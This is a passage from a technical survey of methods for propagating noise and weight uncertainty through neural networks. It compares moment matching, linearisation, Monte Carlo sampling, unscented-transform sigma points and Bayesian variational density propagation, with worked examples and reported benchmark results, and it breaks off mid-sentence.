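Many modern networks use residual layers, which add a layer's input, or a linear function of it, to the output of the nonlinear function. The two parts share noise, so their covariance also enters the variance of the sum. For a ReLU, Kuang and Lin show that the covariance between the rectified value of a pre-activation Y and another Gaussian quantity X is exactly

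Cov(Y, X) · Φ(a)

where a is Y's mean divided by its standard deviation. If X has mean 0 and variance 1 and the layer outputs X + ReLU(X), the two parts have variances of 1 and 0.34 and a covariance of 0.5. The output variance is 2.34. Ignoring the covariance would give 1.34.

Kuang and Lin derived exact formulas for feedforward and residual layers with five activation functions: ReLU, GELU, a step function, sine, and a rescaled Gaussian distribution function. They then tested layer-by-layer propagation on 36 kinds of network, each at three noise levels. Half had five hidden layers of 400 neurons, and the others had 20 of 100. Some had random weights and others were trained. They measured error as the KL divergence from a Gaussian with the network's true output mean and variance, which captures errors in the mean and variance but not how far the true output is from Gaussian. At the highest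 noise level, the median ratio of linearisation's error to their method's was about 340. At the lowest, where linearisation should do well, their method still had the smaller error in all 32 cases with finite results. Diagonal propagation underestimated the spread in many cases.

These networks had only three inputs and one output, and the trained ones had learned just ten random data points. The results support the formulas, but they don't show how large the benefit would be in an image classifier.

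Training can succeed without accurate propagation. Kuang and Lin give a toy example in which a faulty formula assigns a variance of 2a to aZ, where Z has variance 1 and the true variance is a². Training can still make the formula output any desired variance by adjusting a, but the true variance of aZ will usually be different. A network trained with diagonal propagation could likewise produce useful uncertainty estimates even if they don't match the actual effect of input noise.

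### Why exact layers do not make an exact network

The formulas are exact for the first layer when the input is Gaussian. The second layer's pre-activations then have the correct means and covariances, but they are not Gaussian, as in the two-neuron example.

The mean and variance of a ReLU's output depend on the shape of its input distribution, not only on the input's mean and variance. Suppose a pre-activation is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. After a ReLU, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, whereas a Gaussian input with the same mean and variance gives 0.40 and 0.34. Propagating only means and variances therefore introduces errors from the second ReLU onwards, which later layers can amplify. Thompson and McCrory point out that an exact treatment of deeper networks would need the full joint distribution after the second linear step.

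Petersen and colleagues measured how accuracy falls with depth in their Iris networks. The table gives the overlap between the computed and true output distributions, where 100% means they are identical. The full-covariance results use the 2019 approximation.

| ReLU layers | Diagonal, input deviation 0.1 | Full covariance, input deviation 0.1 | Full covariance, input deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
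| 1 | 46% | 99% | 96% |
| 4 | 26% | 97% | 85% |
| 9 | 25% | 93% | 78% |
| 14 | 27% | 89% | 76% |
| 24 | 28% | 83% | 62% |

Most of the error from diagonal propagation arises in the first few layers, while the full-covariance method loses accuracy gradually, partly because the 2019 formula is inexact and partly because the Gaussian shape limits the overlap with the true distribution. With four ReLU layers and an input deviation of 1, a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 output samples overlapped the true distribution by 79%, compared with 85% for the propagated Gaussian. This is possible because matching the mean and variance minimises the KL divergence, not the total variation distance that determines the overlap.

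The error also grows with input noise. With four ReLU layers, the full-covariance method estimated the output deviation at 85% to 93% of its true value when the input deviation was 1, and at 60% to 67% when it was 10.

Wright and colleagues found much smaller errors. They built random networks with four and eight layers, both fully connected and convolutional, and compared the computed output variance with an estimate from 75,000 samples. The sampled variance was on average 0.7% to 1.6% higher than the computed one. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the average difference was between 0.1% and 0.9% for each of the ten logits. An earlier method by Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), which also simplifies the network itself, underestimated the same variances much more, with sampled values 38% to 73% higher than the computed ones.

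The number of noise sources may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. The Iris networks have four noisy inputs, so many neurons vary together and their sums can stay far from Gaussian. The networks of Wright and colleagues have at least 100. But the experiments also differ in noise, weights and covariance formula, and no test has separated these factors.

Kuang and Lin prove a bound on the error for small noise. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the average of any smooth test function whose first four derivatives never exceed 1 in size. As the input's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to λ, the error of moment matching shrinks at least as fast as λ⁴, while the error of linearisation generally shrinks as λ². Halving the noise therefore cuts the bound for moment matching to a sixteenth and generally cuts the error of linearisation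 to a quarter.

The proof expands a test function around the mean output. The first two terms cancel because the mean and covariance match. The third depends on the output's skewness, which is of order 1/λ⁴ because the input is symmetric. Linearisation leaves out the shift in the mean, which is of order 1/λ². In a test on a deep network with sine functions, both methods' errors shrank at rates consistent with this difference.

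The bound can grow exponentially with depth, because it multiplies each layer's error by a factor for every later layer, and these factors depend on the sizes of the weights. It also requires nonlinear functions with four bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. For a ReLU neuron whose input has a mean of exactly zero, reducing the noise doesn't make the output more Gaussian, because the output is still zero with probability one half.

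### Tracking more than means and covariances

One remedy is to record how far each layer's distribution departs from a Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2026) does this with cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure the departure from one. Third-order cumulants, for instance, describe skewness in single neurons and in groups of up to three.

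The method tracks all cumulants up to an order K. The linear step transforms them exactly. For the nonlinear function, the method uses a truncated series that includes the covariance series of Wright and colleagues as a special case. Truncation works well for two different neurons because their covariance in a wide random network is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons per layer, so its higher powers shrink quickly as n grows. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with n, so the method uses separate expansions for variances and other terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

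Wu and colleagues conclude from the same argument that exact formulas for the covariances between different neurons would hardly improve the estimated mean output in their setting. The gains that Kuang and Lin report are consistent with this, because their networks have only three inputs and some have trained weights, so their neurons can be strongly correlated.

The task is to estimate the mean output of a network with known, randomly drawn weights when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 2, the method takes about as much compute as n samples but is as accurate as about n² samples, ignoring constants that grow with depth. The proof covers polynomial functions, and experiments with ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide agree with it.

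The advantage over sampling shrinks sharply as networks get deeper. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, a higher K can increase the error. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in seconds is smaller because minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

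Cumulant propagation has its largest advantage over sampling when estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a value in the last layer exceeds a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,700 samples. Sampling with that much computation is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,700, but cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower. They hope that training on such estimates could one day prevent failures too rare to appear in a sample.

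In their one small training experiment, a network with eight neurons per layer learned to imitate a random network with 16, using slightly more computation than ordinary training on samples. The accuracy guarantees hold for random weights, but training makes weights less random. The method also averages over a broad range of inputs rather than small noise around one image, so these results are not evidence about the robustness of trained classifiers.

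### Memory and time

The table shows how the computational requirements of a fully connected layer with n neurons and n inputs grow with n. It omits constant factors except where they help the comparison.

| Method | Numbers to store | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass | n | n² |
| Diagonal propagation | 2n | 2n² |
| Sampling, s samples | n per sample | s·n² |
| Full covariance | n² | n³ |
| Cumulants up to third order | n³, or n² in compressed form | n⁴, or n³ in compressed form |

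The cubic time for full covariance comes from the matrix product WΣWᵀ. The covariance formulas themselves need only one evaluation per pair of neurons.

In Kuang and Lin's tests, full-covariance propagation took 88 milliseconds for a network with 400 neurons per layer, compared with 1.8 seconds for 65,536 samples. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, one full-covariance pass takes as long as about 3,200 samples. Sampling is therefore a practical alternative when a rough estimate is enough.

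Covariance matrices are much larger in convolutional networks, because every channel has a neuron at every image position. A layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 neurons, so its covariance matrix for a single image has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Petersen and colleagues calculated that one pass with the 2019 method through their MNIST network would take more than 12,500 times as long as an ordinary pass, and they left the method out of their larger experiments.

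In tests, diagonal propagation added less than 1% to the training time of a three-layer convolutional network, but it roughly tripled the time a ResNet-18 took per pass through the training data, from 9.9 to 30.7 seconds.

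## Linearising the network or passing samples

Full-covariance propagation is expensive because it builds a covariance matrix for every layer. Linearisation keeps the correlations without building any of these matrices. It replaces the network f with its tangent at the mean input μ:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + J(x − μ)

J is the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. If the input is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, the output of this tangent is exactly Gaussian, with mean f(μ) and covariance JSJᵀ. An ordinary forward pass on μ therefore computes the output mean.

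The same rule works when the weights are also random. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) applies it to networks that use their own output as the next input. The output covariance is then the sum of a term for input noise, a term for weight noise and two terms for the correlation between them.

### Covariance from the Jacobian

Linearising layer by layer gives the same result as linearising the whole network at once because, by the chain rule, the network's Jacobian J is the product of the layers' Jacobians. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. Backpropagation produces one row of J per backward pass, so a classifier with ten classes needs ten passes, and one with 1,000 classes would need about 1,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, J has 30,720 entries, while the covariance matrix of a single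 convolutional layer can have billions.

When the network is linearised and the pixel noise is independent with standard deviation σ, a logit's standard deviation is σ times the length of its gradient, just as a weighted sum's is σ times the length of its weight vector. The difference between two logits decides between two classes, and its standard deviation can be computed with one backward pass.

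The tangent is accurate only near the mean. A ReLU network is linear within each pattern of active and inactive neurons, so linearisation is exact as long as the noise doesn't switch any neuron on or off. Larger noise can cause large errors. In an example by Kuang and Lin, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ passes through a sine function. Linearisation gives the output a variance of σ², but the true variance never exceeds ½. For σ = 3, the linearised variance is 9 instead of 0.50.

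### The best fit after one ReLU

Petersen and colleagues call their version of linearisation stable distribution propagation. A family of distributions is stable if sums of independent members stay in the family, as sums of Gaussians do, so the method handles linear steps exactly. At a ReLU, it keeps the mean and variance if the mean is zero or positive, and sets both to zero if the mean is negative.

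They prove that this method, though it looks crude, gives the best Gaussian approximation of a single ReLU's output in total variation distance. Let the pre-activation have mean m and probability p₀ of being below zero. The ReLU's output is then exactly zero with probability p₀. A Gaussian with nonzero variance assigns probability zero to any single value, so its probability for the event "the output is exactly zero" is off by p₀. Its total variation distance from the true output distribution is therefore at least p₀.

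If m is positive, the unchanged Gaussian reaches this lower limit. It agrees with the true distribution at every positive value, and its only error is to spread the probability p₀ over negative values instead of placing it at zero. The alternative is a Gaussian with no variance, which puts all its probability on one point. If that point is zero, the distance from the true distribution is 1 − p₀. This is larger than p₀ when m is positive, because p₀ is then below one half, and smaller when m is negative. The two distances are equal when m = 0.

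### Cauchy noise

The proof also covers the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with such heavy tails that its mean and variance are undefined. Moment matching therefore can't handle it. A Cauchy distribution has a median and a scale γ, and half its probability lies within γ of the median. When independent Cauchy variables enter a weighted sum, their scales add up:

scale_i = Σ_j |W_ij| γ_j

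The average of 100 independent Cauchy variables with scale 1 still has scale 1, whereas the average of 100 independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1.

For a whole linearised network, the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries replace |W_ij|. If every input has the same scale γ, an output's scale is γ times the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives. This is also the largest change that an adversarial perturbation of L-infinity size γ can cause in the linearised network. The same relation holds between Gaussian noise and perturbations measured by L2 size.

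Petersen and colleagues tested Gaussian and Cauchy noise on ordinary MNIST classifiers that could decline to answer. Half of the test images were handwritten letters, for which every answer is wrong. They averaged the error rate over all levels of declining, so lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 12.5%. Ranking answers by the uncertainty of the softmax output scored 21.4%, propagating Gaussian noise scored 20.4%, and propagating Cauchy noise scored 19.2%. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.6 to 1.0 points, so Cauchy noise has a fairly clear advantage over the plain softmax, but Gaussian noise does not.

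### Accuracy and running time

On the Iris networks, Petersen and colleagues compared linearisation with moment matching that keeps covariances, using the 2019 approximation. The table shows the overlap between the computed and true output distributions.

| ReLU layers | Linearisation, input deviation 0.1 | Moment matching, input deviation 0.1 | Linearisation, input deviation 10 | Moment matching, input deviation 10 |
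|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 86% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 81% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | 76% | 70% |
| 9 | 96% | 93% | 73% | 61% |
| 24 | 92% | 83% | 62% | 47% |

Moment matching performs better in shallow networks with large noise, and linearisation performs better in deep ones. However, the results for deep networks vary a lot. With 24 ReLU layers and an input deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation across the ten trained networks was 11 points for linearisation and 18 for moment matching.

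Overlap is one minus the total variation distance, the measure for which linearisation is optimal at a single ReLU. The results differ under the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With four ReLU layers and an input deviation of 1, this distance was 6.6 for linearisation, 6.4 for moment matching and 21.4 for diagonal moment matching. The difference between linearisation and moment matching was much smaller than the variation between networks.

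When the input noise is large, moment matching underestimates the spread of these networks' outputs, while linearisation overestimates it. With four ReLU layers and an input standard deviation of 10, linearisation overestimates the spread by a factor of about two. Linearisation applies the slope at the data point to inputs far away, where the network's slope may be quite different.

In the CIFAR-10 test on ResNet-18, keeping the covariances helped linearisation most at low noise. At a noise level of 0.01, full linearisation had an average total variation distance of 0.0007, about a quarter of the diagonal version's. At 0.05 the average was 0.011, about half that of either diagonal method. The standard deviation across images for the 0.0007 figure is ten times the average, so a few images must account for most of the error. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as an ordinary prediction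 with all its probability on one class. This might also have scored well at a noise level of 0.01, which seldom changes the predicted class.

This accuracy makes training slower. One pass through the training data took 251 seconds with full linearisation, 28.5 seconds with diagonal linearisation and 9.85 seconds with ordinary training. Full linearisation needs a backward pass for each of the ten classes, and training then has to differentiate the result again. For a three-layer convolutional network, the times were 20.8 seconds with covariances, 6.31 without them and 6.29 for ordinary training.

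### The case for matching moments

Neuron B from the earlier two-layer example has a pre-activation with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. Noise activates it 31% of the time, and its output has mean 0.198 and variance 0.171. Linearisation sets both output values to zero. If the pre-activation mean were slightly above zero, linearisation would pass on the full variance of 1, although the true output variance is about 0.34 when that mean is just above or below zero.

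The linearisation error carries over to the next layer. In the two-layer example, linearisation gives the second pre-activation a mean of −0.2, so the final output has a mean and variance of zero. Moment matching comes within 2% of the true mean and recovers three quarters of the variance.

For neuron B alone, the better method depends on how one measures the error:

| Measure of error | Linearisation | Moment matching |
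|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Error in the mean | 0.198 | 0 |
| Error in the variance | 0.171 | 0 |

The matched Gaussian has a large total variation distance because it assigns zero probability to an output of exactly zero, which has a true probability of 69%. Spreading this probability over nearby values adds little to the Wasserstein distance, so the two methods differ much less by that measure. For a neuron with a mean of exactly zero and the same standard deviation, moment matching has the smaller Wasserstein distance, 0.25 compared with 0.40 for linearisation. Petersen and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the mean, with linearisation having the smaller Wasserstein distance except when the mean was very close to zero.

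The KL divergence is infinite for every Gaussian here, because the true output takes a single value with positive probability and a Gaussian with any spread does not. But the part that depends on the Gaussian's mean and variance is finite for any positive variance. Moment matching minimises this part, which grows without limit as the variance shrinks to zero. A user who scores predictions by the probability density they give to the observed value would therefore reject the linearised answer.

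The best fit for each neuron's output may not give the best fit for the sum of the outputs. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the outputs of 100 independent copies of neuron B. The sum is close to Gaussian, with mean 19.8 and standard deviation 4.1. Linearisation predicts a sum of exactly zero, which almost never happens, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is now nearly 1. Moment matching gives the correct mean and variance. The theorem's guarantee applies to one ReLU with one input and doesn't extend to layers.

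The two groups reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different measures. Petersen and colleagues mainly report overlap, for which linearisation is optimal for a single neuron. Kuang and Lin compare each result with a Gaussian that has the true mean and variance, which favours methods that get those moments right. They also tested step functions, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so linearisation gives the output no variance. Linearisation is a good choice for a trained network when the noise is too small to switch many neurons on or off, since it leaves the predictions unchanged and keeps the correlations. When the noise often switches neurons and the user needs an accurate mean or variance, moment matching should be better in theory, although the results on deep Iris networks show that it isn't always better in practice.

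### Random samples through the whole network

Plain Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N noisy inputs, avoids both kinds of approximation. If the output has standard deviation s, the typical error of the estimated mean is s/√N. Reducing this error to s/10 takes 100 samples, and reducing it to s/100 takes 10,000.

The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula, so a network that takes a photograph needs no more samples than one that takes four flower measurements to reach the same relative error in one output. Estimating a covariance matrix for many neurons is harder. With 100 samples of 576 neurons, the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least 477 independent directions, whatever the true variances are. This matters for hidden layers but not much for ten logits.

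The estimated mean and variance are correct on average, but they don't describe the shape of the distribution. For this reason, in the earlier Iris comparison with four ReLU layers and an input deviation of 1, the Gaussian fitted to samples had an overlap of 79% whether it was fitted to 100 samples or 1,000. The linearised Gaussian reached 87%. Keeping the samples instead of fitting a Gaussian to them avoids this error.

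Petersen and colleagues also used sampling to produce 95% prediction intervals on eight regression datasets. On one of these, about the energy efficiency of buildings, the intervals had an average width of 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with 1,000. Linearisation gave an average width of 0.05 without sampling, but its intervals contained the correct value 91% of the time, compared with 95% for 1,000 samples.

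### Sigma points

The unscented transform replaces random samples with a few fixed, weighted ones, called sigma points. Engineers developed it for Kalman filters, which track a changing system from noisy measurements. For one Gaussian quantity with mean m and standard deviation s, it uses three points:

- m, with weight κ/(κ + 1)
- m + s√(κ + 1), with weight 1/(2(κ + 1))
- m − s√(κ + 1), with weight 1/(2(κ + 1))

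The number κ sets how far apart the points are. Their weighted mean and variance equal m and s² for any positive κ. With κ = 2, the outer points are 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, and the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This choice also matches the Gaussian's third, fourth and fifth moments, so the computed mean output is exact when the function is a polynomial of degree five or less.

For neuron B, the points are −0.5, 1.232 and −2.232. The ReLU turns them into 0, 1.232 and 0. Their weighted mean is 1.232/6 = 0.205, and their weighted variance is 1.232²/6 − 0.205² = 0.211. The exact values are 0.198 and 0.171. Random sampling would need about 3,000 samples for a typical error this small in the mean, and about 170 for one this small in the variance.

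Evaluating a function only at fixed points can miss what it does between them. Kuang and Lin choose a sine wave that crosses zero at all three points. The transform then returns a mean and variance of zero, but the true variance is about 0.5 for the points above and s = 1.

*Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities* (Schodt, 2024) applied the three sigma points to each neuron separately and used the diagonal formulas for linear steps. The test network had random weights and two hidden layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons, and it learned a simple function with noise of varying size. The three sigma points performed as well as about 128 random samples at each activation and were roughly ten times faster. They also matched the exact leaky ReLU formulas with a similar amount of computation. The method's main advantage is that it works without exact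 formulas for each activation function. But it is a form of diagonal propagation, so it ignores correlations between neurons.

To include correlations among d quantities, the transform computes a square root of their covariance matrix and places points on either side of the mean along each column. This gives 2d points, or 2d + 1 with the mean itself. *Unscented Autoencoder* (2023) argues that such points can match the true mean and covariance more closely than the same number of random samples. However, the number of passes through the network grows with the number of inputs, as *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (2019) points out, and a CIFAR-10 image would need 6,145.

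The points also move further out as d grows, because each has a weight of only about 1/(2d) and together they must still reproduce the full variance in every direction. For a CIFAR-10 image with independent pixel noise, using the simplest square root moves one pixel at a time by about 55 standard deviations. At a noise level of 0.1, this changes the pixel by 5.5, although valid values run only from 0 to 1. A later version of the transform has extra settings that pull the points inwards. In Kuang and Lin's tests with large noise, the median error relative to their moment matching was about 33 times as large for the original version, about 340 times for linearisation and about 2,000 times for the later version.

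In *PremiUm-CNN*, Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2021) use the transform at every activation layer of a convolutional network with random weights. For MNIST, the convolution produces maps of 24 × 24 neurons, so each map needs 1,152 points. They state that the method captures at least the second-order terms of the function's Taylor series, which linearisation omits. A ReLU has no Taylor series at its corner, so this argument doesn't cover neurons near the threshold.

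Suppose neuron B is one of 576 independent neurons and the square root is again the simplest one. Only two of the 1,152 points then move it, each by 24 standard deviations. The computed mean is 0.02 and the variance 0.48, both much less accurate than with three points for that neuron alone.

Dera and colleagues also built a linearised version. On clean MNIST images, the unscented version was 97.9% accurate and the linearised one 97.8%. The unscented version took 0.026 seconds per image, the linearised one 0.012, and an ordinary network 0.0002. They describe the computational complexity as comparable to that of an ordinary network, which is true of the number of parameters but not of these running times.

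### Sampling at each activation

The ensemble method draws random samples inside the network. Carannante, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it because linearisation can fail for strongly curved activation functions. Each layer takes four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the pre-activations by formula.
2. Draw N samples from a Gaussian with this mean and covariance.
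3. Apply the activation function to every sample.
4. Compute the mean and covariance of the results, discard the samples, and pass the two estimates to the next layer.

With unlimited samples, the ensemble method approaches full-covariance moment matching rather than the true distribution, because step 2 assumes a Gaussian at every layer. Plain Monte Carlo avoids this error by sending each sample through the whole network. The ensemble method also linearises the softmax, and at a max-pooling layer it keeps the neuron with the largest mean, ignoring the chance that noise makes another neuron larger.

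Carannante and colleagues found that about twice as many samples as neurons in a feature map worked well, and they used 1,000 for the 576 neurons of the MNIST network. Both accuracy and training time rose with the number of samples. The estimated covariance matrix is still noisy with 1,000 samples. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimates would range from about 0.06 in some directions to 3.1 in others. For a weighted sum whose weights are chosen in advance, however, the typical error in the variance is only about 4.5%. Errors in the next layer's variances should therefore be small unless training produces weights that align with the directions where the estimates are worst.

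For a ReLU, exact formulas now give the same means and covariances without sampling error. The ensemble method is more useful for functions that have no such formula.

### Cost, bias and gradients

The table compares the methods for a ten-class network with CIFAR-10 images as input.

| Method | Error that more samples can't remove | Sampling error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | Curvature and neurons that switch | None | About 10 backward passes |
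| Monte Carlo | None | Falls as 1/√N | N forward passes |
| Sigma points for the whole input | Behaviour between the points | None | 6,145 forward passes |
| Three sigma points per neuron | Behaviour between the points, correlations, Gaussian assumption | None | Diagonal propagation with three evaluations per activation |
| Ensemble at each activation | Gaussian assumption at each layer | Falls as 1/√N | N samples and a covariance matrix per layer |

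Random samples can provide gradients for training if the program writes each sample as m + sz, where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation, and holds the random number z fixed while it differentiates. The gradient of the average loss is then correct on average, but it can be very noisy. When Schodt trained a convolutional network to locate simulated fluorescent molecules in images of 8 × 8 pixels, the gradients exploded with three random samples at each activation, so Schodt used ten for the comparison. The network trained without this problem when it used three sigma points.

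If neuron B's mean input rises slightly, its mean output rises by 0.31 times as much. Moment matching gives this derivative exactly. Three sigma points give 0.17, because only the point with weight 1/6 is active. Three random samples give 0.31 on average, but a third of the time all three are inactive and the estimate is zero.

Linearisation always gives zero for this neuron. In a ReLU network, a small change to a bias alters the linearised variance only if it switches a neuron on or off. Training can therefore lower this variance by changing the weights along active paths, but the variance provides no gradient for moving a neuron towards or away from its threshold.

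## Networks whose weights are random

The methods described so far mostly assume noisy inputs and fixed weights. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights also have distributions, so the hidden values are random even when the input has no noise. Similar layer-by-layer calculations can propagate this randomness to the output.

### Learning a distribution over the weights

Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), often a Gaussian centred on zero, that describes which weights are plausible before any data is observed. The posterior p(w | D) is the distribution of the weights given the training data D. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels.

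A simple example is the one-weight model y = wx + noise, where the noise and the prior on w both have variance 1 and every x equals 1. After n observations, the posterior variance of w is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 after one observation and 0.01 after 99. A Bayesian model predicts by averaging the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. For a network with many weights and nonlinear layers, nobody can compute the posterior or this average exactly.

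Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually a Gaussian, and adjusts q to minimise its KL divergence from the posterior. The posterior is unknown, but minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising a quantity that doesn't contain it, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The expected log-likelihood E_q[log p(D | w)] is high when weights drawn from q fit the data. The divergence KL(q ‖ p) penalises a q that is far from the prior. For one weight with mean m and variance v, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals

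½(m² + v − 1 − ln v)

This is zero when q equals the prior. It grows without limit as v approaches zero, so training can't remove all uncertainty. The m² term penalises large weights, as weight decay does.

The expected log-likelihood generally has no exact formula, but it can be estimated by sampling weights or by propagating a distribution through the network.

### Sampling the weights

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced the sampling method Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has two learned parameters, μ and ρ, and a training step works as follows:

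1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ε for each weight.
2. Set the weight to μ + σε, where σ = ln(1 + exp(ρ)) is always positive.
3. Run an ordinary forward pass with these weights and estimate the ELBO.
4. Compute the gradients by backpropagation and update μ and ρ.

The method works with any architecture, because every pass is an ordinary one, and it only doubles the number of parameters. But it doesn't compute a variance for each neuron, so to measure uncertainty the user has to run the trained network several times with different weights and compare the outputs. As with sampled activations, the gradients are correct on average but noisy, and this noise is the main reason to compute the expected log-likelihood by propagation instead.

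### The variance of a product

When the weights are random, a pre-activation f = wᵀb is a sum of products of random weights and random inputs. Suppose the weights w have mean m_w and covariance S_w, and the inputs b have mean m_b and covariance S_b. If w and b are independent, the mean of f is m_wᵀm_b.

To find the variance, write f² as wᵀbbᵀw. This equals tr(wwᵀbbᵀ), where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Independence means that the average of this product is the product of the averages:

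E[f²] = tr((S_w + m_w m_wᵀ)(S_b + m_b m_bᵀ))

Multiplying out gives four terms, one of which is the squared mean (m_wᵀm_b)². Subtracting it leaves

Var(f) = tr(S_w S_b) + m_wᵀS_b m_w + m_bᵀS_w m_b

Suppose there is a single weight with mean 2 and variance 0.1, and its input has mean 3 and variance 0.5.

| Term | Value in the example | Source of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| m_wᵀS_b m_w | 2² × 0.5 = 2.0 | Noise in the input, scaled by the mean weight |
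| m_bᵀS_w m_b | 3² × 0.1 = 0.9 | Uncertainty about the weight, scaled by the mean input |
| tr(S_w S_b) | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Weight and input deviating from their means together |

The total variance is 2.95. It would be 2.0 if the weight were known exactly, as the rule for fixed weights in the earlier sections gives, and 0.9 if the input were clean. The first layer of a Bayesian network has only this variance from the weights when its input is a fixed image, as *Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning* (2023) notes.

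The formula gives the correct mean and variance, but the product of two Gaussians is not Gaussian. Kuang and Lin point out that this adds an error to propagation through a Bayesian network, even with exact formulas for the activation functions. In their test on a network with one hidden layer, the exact activation formulas still gave results closer to the sampled predictions than the other approximations did.

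### Variational density propagation

*Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2019) used the product formula to carry means and covariances through convolutional networks. Dera and colleagues extended the method in 2021 under the name variational density propagation.

Each kernel, the block of weights that a convolution applies at every position, has a Gaussian distribution. A 5 × 5 kernel that reads 32 channels has 800 weights, and their full covariance matrix has 320,400 distinct entries. The method reduces these to 558 by assuming a Kronecker structure, in which the covariance of two weights is the product of three numbers, one for their rows, one for their columns and one for their channels.

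The experiments use a much simpler version. All weights in a kernel are independent and have the same variance, so the method adds one parameter per kernel. By the 2021 paper's count, an example network with 25,280 parameters needs 202 more. The 2019 paper criticises earlier work for assuming that the weights within a kernel are independent, but its own experiments make the same assumption. Because the variance is shared, the simpler version also can't capture cases where the data determine some weights in a kernel better than others.

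A forward pass through the linearised version has five kinds of step:

1. At the first convolution, arrange the image patches as the rows of a matrix X. A kernel with mean m and covariance Σ produces pre-activations with mean Xm and covariance XΣXᵀ. They are exactly Gaussian because the image is fixed.
2. At an activation function, apply the function to the means and multiply each covariance by the slopes at the two neurons' means. Other versions use sigma points or random samples here.
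3. At a max-pooling layer, keep the neuron with the largest mean in each patch, along with its variance and covariances.
4. At later convolutions and fully connected layers, use the product formula.
5. At the softmax, apply the function to the mean logits and compute the output covariance as JSJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the softmax and S is the covariance of the logits.

Under linearisation, variances don't affect the means, so the network predicts the same class as an ordinary network with the mean weights. This is a problem for the 2019 paper's suggestion that the network is robust because it weighs features according to its confidence in them. The linearised forward pass doesn't do this, so any gain in accuracy over an ordinary network has to come from different mean weights, learned in training.

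The softmax step also makes the output variance hard to interpret. With two classes, linearisation multiplies the variance of the logit difference by p²(1 − p)², where p is the probability of one class. This factor is 0.0625 when p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p = 0.99, so the same uncertainty in the logits produces an output variance about 640 times larger in the first case. The computed variance can also exceed 0.25, the maximum possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. Carannante and colleagues, who use the same softmax step, report a variance of 6.8 for a class with a mean probability of 0.82.

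The 2021 paper also includes an 18-layer residual network. Its implementation replaces the Jacobian of each residual block with the identity matrix, so the covariance passes through the block unchanged. The random weights inside the blocks therefore contribute nothing to the output covariance.

### What the independence assumptions leave out

Dera and colleagues assume that all kernels are independent, within a layer and across layers, and that the same is true of the weight vectors in a fully connected layer. Independence across layers makes each layer's weights independent of its inputs, which the product formula requires.

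The method also sets the covariance between different kernels' outputs to zero before the fully connected layer. With a fixed image, this is correct after one convolution but generally wrong after two, because every kernel in the second layer takes the same random outputs from the first as input.

The assumption that kernels are independent is about how their weights deviate from their means. Dera and colleagues call it reasonable and perhaps even desirable because, they say, it encourages kernels to extract uncorrelated features. But two independent kernels can have identical means and so detect the same feature.

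In the true posterior, weights in different layers are usually dependent. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron, including its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The data therefore constrain products of weights from different layers more tightly than the individual weights. A q with independent layers can't represent this dependence.

### Probabilistic backpropagation

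Some earlier methods for fully connected networks also propagate moments through random weights. *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) uses diagonal propagation with the exact ReLU formulas. A forward pass gives a Gaussian for the output, which determines the probability density Z of the observed target.

The method doesn't maximise the ELBO. It applies Bayes' rule to one training example at a time and replaces each weight's updated distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance:

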